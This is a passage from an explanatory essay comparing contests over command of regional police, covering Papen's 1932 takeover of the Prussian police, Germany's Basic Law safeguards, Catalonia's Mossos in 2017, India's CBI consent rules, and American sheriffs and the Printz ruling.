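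Congress dealt with Clark without putting county police under federal command. The August 1965 Voting Rights Act sent federal examiners to register voters in places like Dallas County, and thousands of Black residents joined the rolls within months. In the May 1966 Democratic primary, they helped Wilson Baker defeat Clark. The local party had thrown out ballots from Black precincts, but a federal court ordered officials to count them.

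## The takeover of the Prussian police in 1932 and Germany's later design

In July 1932, the German government removed the government of Prussia, the country's largest state, and took over its police in a single day without a fight. Hitler became chancellor six months later, and his party inherited the force. The takeover went much further than Congress did in 1965, when it changed who could vote for Alabama's sheriffs but left them in command of their deputies.

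### Why the Prussian police mattered

In 1925, Prussia had about 38 million of Germany's 62 million people. Its interior minister commanded around 90,000 police officers, while the Treaty of Versailles limited the national army to 100,000 men. The national government had hardly any police of its own, so across most of the country it depended on Prussian officers to enforce its laws.

A coalition of Social Democrats, Catholics and liberals had governed Prussia for most of the time since 1920, and it used the police against the Nazi party. Klaus Schönhoven, in *Strategie des Nichtstuns*, describes Social Democratic police chiefs banning Nazi speakers and meetings and confiscating inflammatory papers, although judges undid much of this and the national government did little to help. From 1930 to 1932 the Social Democrats declined to bring down a conservative chancellor who was making harsh budget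 cuts, partly because they wanted to keep their coalition in Prussia and the police posts it gave them.

The coalition lost its majority in the state election of April 1932. The Nazis and the Communists together won 219 of the 423 seats but would not work with each other, and the other parties could not form a majority without one of them. Otto Braun, the Social Democratic premier, resigned with his cabinet and stayed on as a caretaker.

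In June a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, took office with a conservative cabinet that relied on the support of President Paul von Hindenburg and had almost none in parliament. Papen lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi party's uniformed paramilitary force, and the fighting between Nazis and Communists grew worse. *The Death of the Prussian Republic* (Beck, 1959) gives the death tolls on four successive Sundays as 5, 5, 19 and 19. Most of the last nineteen died during an SA march in Altona, a Prussian town next to Hamburg. Papen cited the bloodshed as proof that Prussia could not keep order. Beck doubts that Prussia was any more violent than the rest of Germany, and Prussia's lawyers later argued that Papen had caused much of the trouble by lifting the SA ban.

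### 20 July 1932

Article 48 of the Weimar constitution gave the president two emergency powers. Its first paragraph let him use the army to force a state to fulfil its duties under national law. Its second let him take whatever measures were necessary when public order was in serious danger. Parliament could demand that he withdraw such measures, but President Hindenburg had dissolved it in June, and the election was not until 31 July.

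In mid-July Hindenburg signed an undated decree and let Papen choose the date. The published text, the *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (1932), has two sections and relies on both paragraphs of Article 48. It made the chancellor commissioner for Prussia, with power to dismiss its ministers, take over the premier's duties himself and appoint others to run the ministries.

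Papen invited three Prussian ministers to his office for ten in the morning on 20 July, supposedly to discuss finance and agriculture, and told them that he now governed their state. Carl Severing, the interior minister, replied that he would "yield only to force". A second decree then declared a state of emergency in Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg. It gave executive power there to the defence minister, General Kurt von Schleicher, and put the uniformed police under military command.

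At eleven the local army commander, General von Rundstedt, telephoned Berlin's police chief, Albert Grzesinski, and asked him to hand over his powers. Grzesinski consulted Severing, who, by Grzesinski's account, advised him to comply. He held out only until a small party of soldiers arrested him, his deputy Bernhard Weiss and the commander of the uniformed police. According to Beck, they were held for an hour and a half.

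Severing had meanwhile agreed with Franz Bracht, Papen's choice to replace him, that he would leave his office at eight that evening after a show of force by the new Berlin police chief and two police officers. *Coup d'Etat*, a press report from the time, says that Severing gave way only when Bracht threatened to arrest him. In both accounts, Severing did not use his 90,000 police to resist. Braun, who was ill, learned by telephone that soldiers had occupied his ministry and that he could no longer use his official car.

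Papen's commissioners then replaced the officials between the minister and the officers on the street. Within two days they dismissed four provincial governors, six vice-governors and ten police chiefs, according to the United Press Association's *Ruthlessness in Prussia*. On 25 July Bracht told the national cabinet that he had almost finished reorganising the Berlin police headquarters. The next day Prussian officials learned that they could now join the Nazi party.

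### Why the Prussian government did not resist

The Social Democratic leaders had decided on 16 July not to risk a civil war. Historians still disagree about whether they were prudent or had lost their nerve.

The army was the most obvious obstacle. It had only slightly more men than the Prussian police, but it had artillery, and the police were spread over a state that stretched from the Rhine to Lithuania. Beck thinks a fight between them would have been bloody and hopeless. He adds that Papen might have called in the SA if the Prussian government had armed the Reichsbanner, the mass league formed to defend the republic. Schönhoven points to Austria, where the workers' movement was more united than in Germany and still lost when it took up arms in 1934.

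It is less clear whether the police would have obeyed an order to resist. Beck thinks they probably would have. Schönhoven expects that they would have sided with the army in a civil war, and he cites Peter Lessmann's study of the force as evidence that the republic could have made little use of it. The officers obeyed their new commanders, but this proves little, because their own minister had told the Berlin police chief to give way.

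A general strike was the other possibility, since one had defeated a military coup in Berlin within days in March 1920. By July 1932, however, 44.4 percent of the members of the Social Democratic trade unions were unemployed and another 22.3 percent were on short time, according to Helga Grebing's essay in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* (Winkler, Klönne and colleagues, 1983). Only a third of members still worked full time, and employers could have replaced strikers with some of the several million unemployed. The Communists were unlikely partners, since they called the Social Democrats "social fascists" and in 1931 had backed the same referendum as the Nazis to bring down Braun's government.

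Braun's ministers also believed they still had lawful remedies. A national election was eleven days away, and they expected the constitutional court to rule for them. Beck also sees a matter of principle, because Papen had justified his action by reasons of state, and the ministers would have adopted the doctrine they condemned if they had responded with unlawful force.

Many later historians blamed the leaders for holding back members who wanted to fight. Grebing objects that this view rests heavily on the memories of people who had been young activists in 1932, because the older and more cautious members had died before anyone interviewed them. She also distinguishes the will to fight from the ability. Josef Felder, a Social Democrat who sat in the national parliament in 1933, remembered that men in the Reichsbanner thought the time had come to fight back, while most workers in his city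 of Augsburg would not act without a signal from the unions.

Beck and Schönhoven disagree about the police, but neither believes that armed resistance could have won. Beck sees a slim chance that defiance would have saved the republic in some other way, since Papen's government might have been unprepared for it. Five months later Schleicher shrank from a civil war against opponents who were less organised and worse armed than the Prussian police. Otto Klepper, Prussia's finance minister, later claimed that he had planned to arrest the national cabinet, but Beck suspects him of exaggerating his role.

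The best argument for resisting is therefore that it would have made the takeover harder to carry out. Schleicher would have had to order soldiers to fire on policemen less than two weeks before an election, and he might have preferred to negotiate. The ministers who decided against resisting did not know what was coming, and for a while waiting seemed to work. Schönhoven notes that the Nazis lost many votes in the national election of November 1932, and that many republican newspapers were hopeful at the end of the year.

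### The court's divided ruling

On 21 July, Prussia asked the constitutional court in Leipzig to suspend the decree until it could hear the case. The court refused on 25 July because a suspension would have meant deciding in advance that no emergency existed. The full ruling took another three months, during which the commissioners kept replacing officials.

At the hearing, Papen's lawyers accused the Prussian government of secret dealings with the Communists and of bias against the Nazis. They also argued that the president alone could judge whether there was an emergency. Gerhard Anschütz, a leading constitutional scholar who appeared for Prussia, answered that the court could review any use of Article 48. In his view the president had to act for the purpose stated in the article, use the mildest means that would work, do no more than the situation required and make no permanent changes.

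The ruling of 25 October partly favoured each side. The judges held that they could review the president's decision and found that Prussia had not failed in its duties, so the first paragraph of Article 48 did not apply. But they accepted that public order had been in serious danger and that this justified action under the second paragraph, even if the national government had helped to create the danger. Papen could therefore take over the ministers' powers temporarily, but he could not remove the ministers permanently. They kept the right to represent Prussia in its own parliament, in the national chamber of the states and in dealings with other states.

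Braun's cabinet could meet again, but Bracht kept control of the police. The Northern Advocate's *Reich and Prussia* (1932) reported from Berlin that three governments, including the national one, now existed side by side. The judgment did little to restrain Papen, whose commissioners abolished the Prussian welfare ministry by decree within days. The Weimar Republic's *October 1932*, a chronology, treats the ruling as validating the coup in practice. Beck defends the judges, arguing that the second paragraph set few limits they could have enforced. He may be right about the law, but the ruling came too late to protect the police, because Papen had already replaced many of the chiefs who might have taken orders from Braun.

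### What command of the force made possible

When Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian interior ministry. A presidential decree of 6 February took away what the court had left to Braun's government, and Göring then replaced police chiefs and other officials who were unsympathetic to the Nazis (*Ministerial Continuity, 1932-33*). According to a Nuremberg trial transcript reproduced by PHDN (1946), a French history site, he issued directives on 10 and 17 February ordering the police to give the SA, the SS and similar groups their full support and to use firearms against political opponents, whatever the consequences.

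On 22 February he began to swear in members of the SA, the SS and the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league, as auxiliary police. About 50,000 men joined in Prussia, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Photograph of Berlin Police Deputizing Members of the SS*. They wore their party uniforms with a white armband and served under officers of the regular police, which had been breaking up SA meetings a year earlier.

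A decree of 28 February suspended basic civil rights throughout Germany after the parliament building burned down. In March and April the Prussian authorities put around 25,000 people in "protective custody", meaning imprisonment without a court order (Birkbeck, *Mass arrests in 1933*). In other cases the police helped the Nazi takeover by not intervening. In Magdeburg on 8 March, they managed the crowd and directed traffic while SA and Stahlhelm columns marched up to occupy the town hall (Bienert and Lüdicke, *Die Durchsetzung der NS-Herrschaft in den Zentren und der Peripherie Preußens, 1932–1934*).

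Papen's coup made all this easier, but it was probably not essential. Bavaria still controlled its own police when Hitler took office, but lost them on 9 March 1933, when the national government appointed a commissioner. Hindenburg could have signed a decree against Braun for Hitler, as he had for Papen. An independent Prussian police might have held out for a few weeks at most, but those weeks would have included some or all of the campaign for the 5 March election, during which Göring's police and auxiliaries harassed the opposition across three-fifths of the country.

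Prussia was vulnerable because its police were so centralised. The interior minister chose the police chiefs of the big cities, so whoever held his office could soon control the whole force. This made the police a strong counterweight to the national government while Severing was minister, but easy to capture once he had gone. A president who wanted the same control over American police would have to win over or replace thousands of mayors, governors and sheriffs, except in a place like Washington, DC, where federal law allowed the 2025 takeover. A regional force can check a national government only while its officers keep obeying the region. Prussian officers stopped doing so within hours, and Severing himself advised his police chief not to resist.

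The Nazis then removed the regions from policing altogether. On 30 November 1933, Göring made the Gestapo, Prussia's political police, a separate service under his own control and required local forces to follow its directives, according to PHDN (1945), which reproduces an earlier session of the trial. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, became police chief of Munich in 1933 and soon ran the political police throughout Bavaria. Göring made him deputy chief of the Gestapo in 1934, according to the introduction to *The Führer's Decree on the Institution of a Chief of the German Police* (1936) in German History in Documents and Images.

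Hitler's decree of 17 June 1936 put Himmler in charge of all German police. The text, translated in German History in Documents and Images, places him "personally and directly" under the interior minister, Wilhelm Frick. But Himmler also remained head of the SS, where he answered only to Hitler, so Frick had little real authority over him. After the decree, no state or city could withhold its police from the national government.

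### Decentralised police after 1945

The Allies agreed at Potsdam in 1945 to decentralise German government, and in 1947 they formally abolished Prussia. In the western zones they also broke up the police. The Americans gave towns of more than 5,000 people their own forces, and the British set up committees of local councillors to oversee the police in their zone. The Soviet authorities built a centralised police in the east, which later served the East German state. The states later absorbed most of the western town forces to save money and improve coordination, although Munich kept its own until 1975.

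In April 1949 the western military governors wrote to the assembly drafting West Germany's constitution. They would permit federal police bodies to control borders, share information and coordinate certain investigations, but these bodies could not command state or local forces. The new constitution, the Basic Law, follows these terms closely. Under Article 30, the *Länder* (states) hold every public function that the constitution does not give to the federation, including general policing. Germany now has sixteen state police forces, a federal police that guards borders, railways and airports, and a federal criminal police office.

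The drafters gave the federal government some power to intervene in the states, and Articles 35, 37 and 91 of the Basic Law now set out when it may do so. Parliament expanded Articles 35 and 91 in 1968 and Article 35 again in 1972, but it has not changed Article 37.

| Article | When it applies | What the federal government may do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35(2) | A state asks for help with serious disorder or a disaster | Send federal police, and in a disaster also soldiers | The state, by not asking |
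| 35(3) | A disaster or grave accident endangers more than one state | Instruct state governments to lend police to each other, and send federal police or soldiers in support | The Bundesrat, at any time |
| 37 | A state fails in its duties under the constitution or federal law | Take the steps needed to make it comply, and give instructions to all states and their authorities | The Bundesrat, which must agree first |
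| 91(2) | The existence or the free democratic order of the federation or a state is in imminent danger, and the state concerned cannot or will not act | Put that state's police and other states' police under its own command, and send federal police | The Bundesrat, at any time |

Article 37 deals with the same situation as the first paragraph of the old Article 48, and Article 91 covers part of the second. The main change is the role of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments. In 1932 Hindenburg could dissolve the parliament that might have overruled him, but no chancellor or president can dissolve the Bundesrat. A chancellor who did to a state what Papen did to Prussia would need the other states' consent under Article 37, or would risk having them cancel the order under Article 91. A state can also ask the Federal Constitutional Court for an interim order, as Prussia unsuccessfully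 asked the court in Leipzig.

The army's role is also narrower. Since 1968 Article 87a has allowed soldiers to support the police against organised and armed insurgents, but only if the conditions of Article 91(2) are met and the police are not strong enough. Either chamber can end the deployment. The western Allies were still uneasy about Article 91 when they approved the Basic Law in May 1949, and barred its use without their permission. No federal government has taken command of a state's police under Article 91 or used Article 37, which was a model for Article 155 of Spain's constitution.

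These safeguards depend on different parties governing the states, or at least on the states being willing to defend one another. If one party led the federal government and most of the states, the Bundesrat would be unlikely to object. Although Papen misused Article 48, the federal government may need power over state police when extremists control them. By August 1932 Nazis led the governments of several smaller German states, including Thuringia, and commanded their police. A constitution that barred the federal government from ever taking over a state's police would have stopped Papen in Prussia, but it would also have protected these Nazi governments.

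## Regional police and national agencies in Catalonia and India

In October 2017, Spain's government took command of a regional police force, the Catalan Mossos d'Esquadra, under its constitution's equivalent of Germany's Article 37. No German government has used Article 37 to do this. Indian states keep command of their police, and one national investigating agency needs their consent to work on their territory, but the central government can often send a different agency instead.

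### The Mossos d'Esquadra

The Mossos took over ordinary policing in Catalonia from the national forces between 1994 and 2008. By 2017 they had 16,783 officers, including 1,350 trained for riots. The National Police and the Civil Guard, both under the interior ministry in Madrid, kept a smaller presence for work such as border control and counter-terrorism.

The Catalan government pays the Mossos and appoints their chief, but judges and prosecutors direct them when they investigate crimes or carry out court orders. The chief in 2017 was Josep Lluís Trapero, a career officer who had run the force since 2014. Spain's National Court (Audiencia Nacional) later tried him over the independence referendum of 1 October 2017. Its judgment, *Sentencia 20/2020* (2020), is the most detailed account of what the police did.

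### The orders to stop the vote

The Catalan parliament passed a referendum law on 6 September 2017. The Constitutional Court suspended it the next day and warned Trapero and his superiors that they could face prosecution if they helped prepare the vote. Catalonia's chief prosecutor then ordered all three forces to seize ballot boxes and plan how to prevent voting. He put Diego Pérez de los Cobos, a Civil Guard colonel from the interior ministry, in charge of coordinating them.

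The Catalan interior department called this an attempt to take over the Mossos. Trapero's command publicly contradicted the department and said it would obey the prosecutor. But Trapero asked the prosecutor to reconsider, because the law gave coordination to a joint security board. He sent his deputy, Ferran López, to the colonel's meetings.

A search on 20 September showed how much the national forces relied on the Mossos. The Civil Guards told the Mossos only that operations were starting in the province, then entered the Catalan economy department in Barcelona. By the time the Guards asked for a cordon, just after nine in the morning, hundreds of people had surrounded the building and the Guards' cars, with two rifles inside. The first Mossos riot commander to arrive had eight officers available. He later testified that he would have closed the street if he had known in advance. The crowd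 reached 40,000. The court official supervising the search escaped around midnight over a terrace and through the theatre next door. The Civil Guards left in the early hours, after Mossos riot units had charged the people who remained.

On 27 September a judge of Catalonia's high court took over from the prosecutor. She ordered the three forces to stop anyone from using public buildings for the referendum and to close any that opened on the day, without disturbing normal public life. A court official who was present testified that the judge had asked the police chiefs to show patience and restraint. Her order replaced the one from the day before, in which the prosecutor had told the Mossos to seal every polling place.

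Independence campaigners took advantage of the difference by holding film shows, basketball games and parties in the schools that weekend, so that the buildings would still be open on Sunday morning. Mossos patrols filed 4,469 reports on their visits and told the people in charge to leave by six on Sunday, but did not close any of the buildings. The two national forces knew about the occupations and did not close any either.

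Trapero met the Catalan president, Carles Puigdemont, twice that week to warn him of the risk to public order and suggest suspending the vote. At the first meeting, Puigdemont answered that he had a mandate from parliament. At the second, he told the police commanders to do what they thought was their duty.

### 1 October 2017

The three forces had agreed that two Mossos would go to each of 2,259 polling stations, while riot units waited out of sight until the Mossos called them. López testified that the national forces had 6,000 riot officers available and the Mossos about 800. He also said the Mossos had understood there were 200 national units of 50, or 10,000 officers. Trapero's written guidelines barred his officers from using batons on people who resisted passively.

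When the Mossos patrols arrived, crowds that included children and elderly people were blocking most of the doors. At eight the colonel decided to act without the Mossos because, he testified, their patrols were doing nothing. Civil Guards began forcing their way into polling stations at 8.25. At 8.45 López asked the colonel for help at 233 stations but attached the wrong list, which was corrected at 9.11. An interior ministry instruction that the Mossos had not seen gave the main period for action as 7.30 to 10.00, starting before the polls opened.

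| Force | Polling stations closed | Operations in which it used force |
|---|---|---|
| Mossos patrols, early morning | 24 | No figure in the judgment |
| Mossos riot units, during the day | 110 | No figure in the judgment |
| Civil Guard | 49, and it failed to enter 15 more | 35 |
| National Police | 51 | 25 |

Together the three forces closed 234 stations, about one in ten. Another 239 places that the Mossos had visited beforehand never opened for voting. The figures come from each force's own report to the judge, and the Mossos lowered theirs after checking their records. The Mossos closed more stations than the national forces, with far fewer riot officers. This is weak evidence that their method worked better, because they had all day, and a station that closed in the late afternoon had already taken most of its votes.

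The number of injured is still disputed. The Catalan health department first reported 893 people and later 1,066, counting everyone who sought treatment over several days, including people with anxiety attacks. The Spanish government objected that only a handful had needed to be hospitalized. Its interior ministry reported 431 injured officers but said that only 39 had needed immediate medical attention, so both governments were counting minor injuries on their own side. Some injuries were serious, including that of a man in Barcelona who was blinded in one eye by a rubber bullet fired by the National Police. The Mossos had been banned from using such bullets there since 2014.

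By the Catalan government's count, almost 2.3 million people voted, about 43 percent of the electorate, and 90 percent of them chose independence. No independent body could check the result. In practice, substituting thousands of officers from outside the region failed to stop a vote that the local police would not stop by force. Some Mossos went further and obstructed national officers. Trapero took two officers off duty after seeing a video in which they appeared to side with residents, and his command asked internal affairs to investigate others.

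### Article 155 and the trial of Trapero

Article 155 applies when a Spanish region fails in its legal duties or seriously harms the general interest. The national government must first warn the region's president and then win approval for its measures from an absolute majority of the Senate. In 2017 the governing People's Party held that majority by itself, so the Senate was a much weaker obstacle than the Bundesrat would normally be in Germany.

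On 27 October the Catalan parliament declared independence and the Spanish Senate approved direct rule. The prime minister, Mariano Rajoy, dismissed the Catalan government and called a regional election for December. The next day the interior ministry dismissed Trapero and Pere Soler, the Catalan government's director general of police. López became chief, so the Mossos had a commander they knew, whereas Papen had brought in outsiders to purge the Prussian police in 1932.

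The Mossos accepted the takeover without resistance. Trapero had already asked his senior officers to plan for arresting Catalan ministers in case a court ordered it, and on the day of the declaration he wrote to the high court offering his services. The Catalan government regained command of the force in June 2018, when a new administration took office.

Prosecutors nevertheless charged Trapero with rebellion, later reduced the charge to sedition, and asked for ten years in prison. They argued that he had planned an operation he knew would fail. The Supreme Court had already convicted the referendum's leaders of sedition in *Sentencia núm. 459/2019* (2019). They included Joaquim Forn, the Catalan interior minister and Trapero's political superior, who received ten and a half years.

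Two of the three National Court judges acquitted Trapero and his three co-defendants in October 2020. They found no agreement between Trapero and the independence movement. A 2016 entry in a notebook that police had taken from a Catalan official's home supported this finding. It recorded Puigdemont's view that the Mossos would always do what judges told them. The judges also noted that Trapero had put more officers on duty than at any other time in the force's history.

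The judges also reasoned that the order to close polling stations did not oblige the police to prevent the vote regardless of how many people were injured. The European Court of Human Rights expects governments to show some tolerance of peaceful assemblies, even unlawful ones, and the national forces had themselves abandoned some operations because of who was inside the polling stations. The judges added that the state had other lawful remedies, including Article 155, and had not used them before the vote. Trapero's caution may have helped the referendum go ahead, but they considered it a reasonable choice for a police chief.

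The presiding judge, Concepción Espejel, dissented and would have convicted for sedition, Ebre Digital reported. The acquittal did not settle whether a firmer operation could have closed more polling stations, and the majority accepted that Trapero's tactics were open to debate. In practice, the ruling protected a commander who carries out a court's order gently. Judges can give a Spanish regional force direct orders, so it has no right to refuse cooperation as an American city does. Most of its independence lies in deciding how much force to use. Trapero returned as chief the month after the acquittal.

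### What Indian states can refuse

India's constitution assigns police and public order to the states. The Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), the central government's best-known detective agency, gets its powers from the Delhi Special Police Establishment Act of 1946. Section 5 lets the central government extend the CBI's work to a state, but section 6 requires that state's consent. According to Supreme Court Observer, West Bengal has cited section 6 and the constitution's lists of central and state powers to argue that the CBI has no jurisdiction there without the state's consent.

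Most states used to give general consent, which covers whole categories of offence in advance. When a state withdraws it, the CBI must ask for consent case by case. Withdrawal does not stop investigations the agency has already begun. The Supreme Court decided in 2010 that it and the state high courts may order a CBI investigation without the state government's consent.

West Bengal withdrew its general consent on 16 November 2018, about a week after Andhra Pradesh. Its chief minister, Mamata Banerjee, led the Trinamool Congress, a regional party opposed to Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Her state government said the national government was misusing the agency.

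### The Kolkata standoff

On the evening of 3 February 2019, about forty CBI officers went to the home of Rajeev Kumar, the police commissioner of Kolkata, West Bengal's capital. Kumar had helped lead the state's investigation into Saradha, an investment scheme that had collapsed in 2013 and wiped out the savings of more than a million people. The CBI suspected that evidence had gone missing and wanted to question him.

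Kumar's police stopped the officers outside, forced some of them into vehicles and held them at a police station for several hours. Other police surrounded the CBI's offices in the city, and the central government sent paramilitary troops to guard the offices. Banerjee came to Kumar's house and then began a city-centre sit-in, which she called a defence of the constitution.

The withdrawal of consent was a weak legal argument for the state, because the Supreme Court had assigned the Saradha case to the CBI in 2014. The city police said the CBI officers had not produced proper papers. Even so, detaining them was obstruction, closer to the arrest of federal marshals in Ohio in 1857 than to a refusal to help.

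Within two days, the Supreme Court imposed a compromise that required Kumar to answer the CBI's questions in Shillong, the capital of another state, and barred the agency from arresting him for the time being. Banerjee ended her sit-in and claimed a moral victory. The CBI questioned Kumar for several days and later tried to take him into custody, but the high court in Kolkata granted him bail that October, in advance of any arrest. The state had delayed the questioning by less than a week, although its resistance probably helped Kumar stay out of jail.

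### Consent follows the party in power

Other opposition-run states later withdrew consent, including Kerala, Punjab and Jharkhand in 2020, Tamil Nadu in 2023 and Karnataka in 2024. States that restored consent usually did so after a change of government.

| State | Consent withdrawn | Consent restored |
|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | November 2018, under the Telugu Desam Party | June 2019, after the party lost a state election |
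| West Bengal | November 2018, under the Trinamool Congress | June 2026, after the BJP won the state |
| Rajasthan | July 2020, under the Congress party | January 2024, after the BJP won the state |
| Maharashtra | October 2020, under a coalition opposed to the BJP | October 2022, after the coalition split and the BJP joined the government |

Party loyalty does not explain every case, since governments friendly to the centre evidently also prefer to decide who investigates their own staff. Meghalaya's BJP-allied government withdrew consent in 2022. In September 2026 Bihar, where the BJP shares power, issued a notification requiring the CBI to get the state's agreement before investigating state officials (Ramashankar, 2026, *Bihar makes prior state approval mandatory for CBI probes into state officials*). The state police told reporters that the extension of the agency's powers covered only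 central government employees (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Bihar updates CBI probe ambit as per rules of BNS, BNSS*).

Consent can be narrow. In 2023 Jharkhand allowed the CBI to investigate officers of one centrally owned mining company, Central Coalfields. A man accused of taking a bribe there has pointed out that the complaint against him was dated four days before the permission took effect. His case was still before the state's high court in October 2026, according to Choudhary's (2026) order in *Vijay Prasad Mehta @ Bijay Prasad Mehta vs The State*.

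### West Bengal's suit

The CBI kept registering cases in West Bengal after 2018, and in 2021 the state sued the central government in the Supreme Court. According to SCC Online, the state asked the court to declare the new cases unconstitutional and stop the agency from opening more. ThePrint reports that the state also argued that section 6 gives legal form to federalism, which Indian courts treat as part of the constitution's basic structure.

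The central government replied that West Bengal had sued the wrong party, because the CBI was an independent agency that it did not control. The Hindu reports that the judges rejected this argument after reviewing the 1946 Act, which gives the central government control over the agency's creation, powers and supervision. They held that the suit could go ahead in the Supreme Court of India's *The State of West Bengal versus Union of India* (2024), decided on 10 July.

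The 2024 judgment was preliminary and did not decide whether the CBI had acted unlawfully. *West Bengal's challenge to CBI probe is maintainable* (Singh, 2024) reports that the court planned to settle the issues in August and hear the main arguments in September. The ruling did make it harder for ministers to deny responsibility for the CBI when a state objects to its actions.

The dispute changed after the BJP won West Bengal's election in 2026. On 8 June the new chief minister, Suvendu Adhikari, restored general consent. In October the CBI withdrew about twenty petitions to move trials out of West Bengal in cases over the violence that followed the 2021 state election. It had filed them in 2023, while Banerjee was in power, citing fears of witness intimidation (The New Indian Express' *CBI withdraws pleas seeking transfer of 2021 post-poll violence cases* (2026)). The agency told the Supreme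 Court that circumstances had changed (Jain's *CBI Withdraws Plea In Supreme Court To Transfer 2021 West Bengal Post-Poll* (2026)).

### The agencies that need no consent

The Enforcement Directorate, part of the central finance ministry, investigates money laundering under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act of 2002. That law has no equivalent of section 6, so the agency can search homes, freeze assets and arrest people in any state. Bail is unusually hard to get because a judge must normally find reasonable grounds to believe that the accused is not guilty.

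Jharkhand, for example, withdrew consent from the CBI in 2020, but in January 2024 the Enforcement Directorate arrested its chief minister, Hemant Soren, just after he resigned. He spent five months in jail before the state's high court granted him bail and found reason to believe that he was not guilty. He then returned to office.

States keep some influence even over money-laundering cases. Each case depends on an underlying crime, which another police force has usually registered, and if a court throws out the underlying case, the laundering case ends too. The directorate's officers also need protection. In January 2024 a crowd injured several of them when they tried to search the home of a Trinamool politician, Sheikh Shahjahan, in the West Bengal village of Sandeshkhali. The state police took 55 days to arrest him.

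India's Parliament created the National Investigation Agency after the Mumbai attacks of 2008. The central government can transfer a terrorism case to the agency without asking the state, whose police must then hand over their files. The Act that created the agency also requires state governments to assist it, which Congress could not order an American state to do. In January 2020, a new government in Maharashtra was considering a review of a case in which the state's police had accused activists and academics of Maoist links. The central government transferred the case to the agency before the review could begin.

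### Whom the consent rule protects

Critics say that state politicians who withhold consent are often protecting themselves. *West Bengal Government restores full CBI authority* (Singh, 2026) reports that this accusation was common in West Bengal and that case-by-case permission slowed investigations into recruitment and cooperative-sector fraud. Within weeks of taking office, the BJP government approved prosecutions that allowed the CBI to charge nine officials in pending cases. This supports the accusation, although a new government also has reasons to prosecute people who served its rival.

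Evidence also supports the states' complaint about misuse. In 2022 the Indian Express found that the Enforcement Directorate had investigated 121 prominent politicians since the BJP came to power in 2014, and that 115 of them belonged to the opposition. Some of them may be guilty, but an agency that chose its targets without regard to party would be unlikely to produce that ratio, even allowing for the opposition's control of many states.

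A dispute in Karnataka in August 2026 involved both problems. The CBI wanted to prosecute a state minister, B. Nagendra, over money allegedly stolen from a public body that supports tribal communities. A fellow minister, Priyank Kharge, insisted that the agency needed the state government's approval first (Amar Ujala, *कर्नाटक*, 2026). The CBI applied to the state's governor, whom the central government chooses (Manjula VN, *ವಾಲ್ಮೀಕಿ ನಿಗಮ ಹಗರಣ*, 2026). Nagendra resigned within days, 25 days after joining the cabinet (The New Indian Express, *Karnataka Governor accepts Nagendra's resignation as minister*, 2026).

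A better design would let someone other than the two rival governments decide. Indian courts already do this when they order CBI investigations, as the Supreme Court did in the Saradha case. But somebody has to bring a case first, and judges may take years to decide it.

### Suspending command and withholding consent

Article 155 lets Spain's national government take over the region's officers, files and buildings at once, but the government has to defend the step in the Senate and govern the region afterwards. Rajoy waited until almost four weeks after the referendum to use it. An Indian state can use Section 6 by issuing a single notification, but this restrains only one agency and adds nothing to the state's own powers. Banerjee, for example, commanded Kolkata's police both before and after she withdrew consent.

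India's central government also has a power like Article 155. Article 356 of the constitution lets it suspend a state's government and run the state itself, including its police. Central governments have done this more than a hundred times since 1950, often to remove opponents, though much less freely since the Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that courts can review the practice. Sending another agency is politically easier, because the state government stays in office and its police carry on as before.

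The Spanish government also depended more on local police than the Indian government did. It needed officers at more than two thousand polling stations to stop two million people from voting on the same day, and only the Mossos had enough officers. India's Enforcement Directorate needed a small team and bank records to arrest one chief minister.

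## Sheriffs who refuse to enforce gun laws

An elected sheriff who defies a law is harder to remove than a Catalan police chief or an Indian police commissioner. Since the 1990s, many American sheriffs have refused to enforce gun laws passed by Congress or by their own state legislatures. The anti-commandeering rule protects sheriffs who refuse to carry out a federal programme, but it does not protect them against their own state.

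### An elected police chief

The office of sheriff came from England, where kings appointed sheriffs to enforce orders and collect taxes. According to The Marshall Project's *We Surveyed U.S. Sheriffs. See Their Views on Power, Race and Immigration* (2022), American colonists began electing their own in the 1600s to weaken the crown, and many states later wrote the office into their constitutions. Besides running jails, most sheriffs today send deputies on patrol, especially in rural areas. Only 18 states require candidates for sheriff to have particular qualifications or experience.

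Sheriffs are independent of mayors and governors because they are elected, but voters do not always hold them accountable. "Everyone's your boss; no one's your boss," a Minnesota sheriff told The Marshall Project. Sheriffs serve about eleven years on average and often run unopposed, while police chiefs generally last no more than six years. Some sheriffs have fired deputies who announced they would run against them.

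The rules for removing a sheriff vary by state. County boards set the sheriff's budget but usually cannot dismiss the sheriff. Florida's governor can suspend a sheriff, and the state senate then decides whether to make the removal permanent. The sheriff of Broward County lost his post this way in 2019 after the Parkland school shooting. Other states rely on recall elections or lawsuits. A federal judge cannot dismiss a sheriff but can order one to obey federal law and punish defiance. Joe Arpaio, the sheriff of Maricopa County, Arizona, kept detaining people suspected of being in the country illegally after a judge ordered him to stop. Voters voted him out in 2016, a judge convicted him of criminal contempt in 2017, and President Trump pardoned him a few weeks later.

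### The Brady Act and *Printz*

In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act, which required background checks on people buying handguns from dealers. The act directed the attorney general to have a national instant check system working by November 1998. Teaching American History's *Printz v. United States* explains that the chief law enforcement officer of each locality had to do the checks until then.

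A dealer had to send the buyer's form to a local law enforcement officer, usually a police chief or sheriff, within a day and then wait up to five business days before completing the sale. The officer had to make a "reasonable effort" to find out whether the buyer could lawfully own a handgun, using local, state and national records. He did not have to stop an illegal sale, but if he told the dealer that a buyer was ineligible, he had to give the buyer written reasons on request. If he found no objection, he had to destroy the form.

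Jay Printz, the sheriff of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack, the sheriff of Graham County, Arizona, brought separate suits with help from the National Rifle Association (NRA). Both won at trial and lost on appeal. In June 1997 the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four.

Justice Scalia had no constitutional text to rely on, so he argued from history, constitutional structure and the 1992 radioactive waste case. Early Congresses had given duties to state judges, but he found almost no early statute that ordered state executive officers to run a federal programme. He thought federal power would grow enormously if Congress could use the police of fifty states at no cost. The Constitution also makes the president responsible for carrying out federal law, and the Brady Act gave part of that job to thousands of local officers whom no president could dismiss. The government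 replied that the checks were minor clerical work. Scalia answered that deciding what counts as a reasonable effort is a policy choice, and that a light burden made no difference when the law's whole purpose was to direct state officers.

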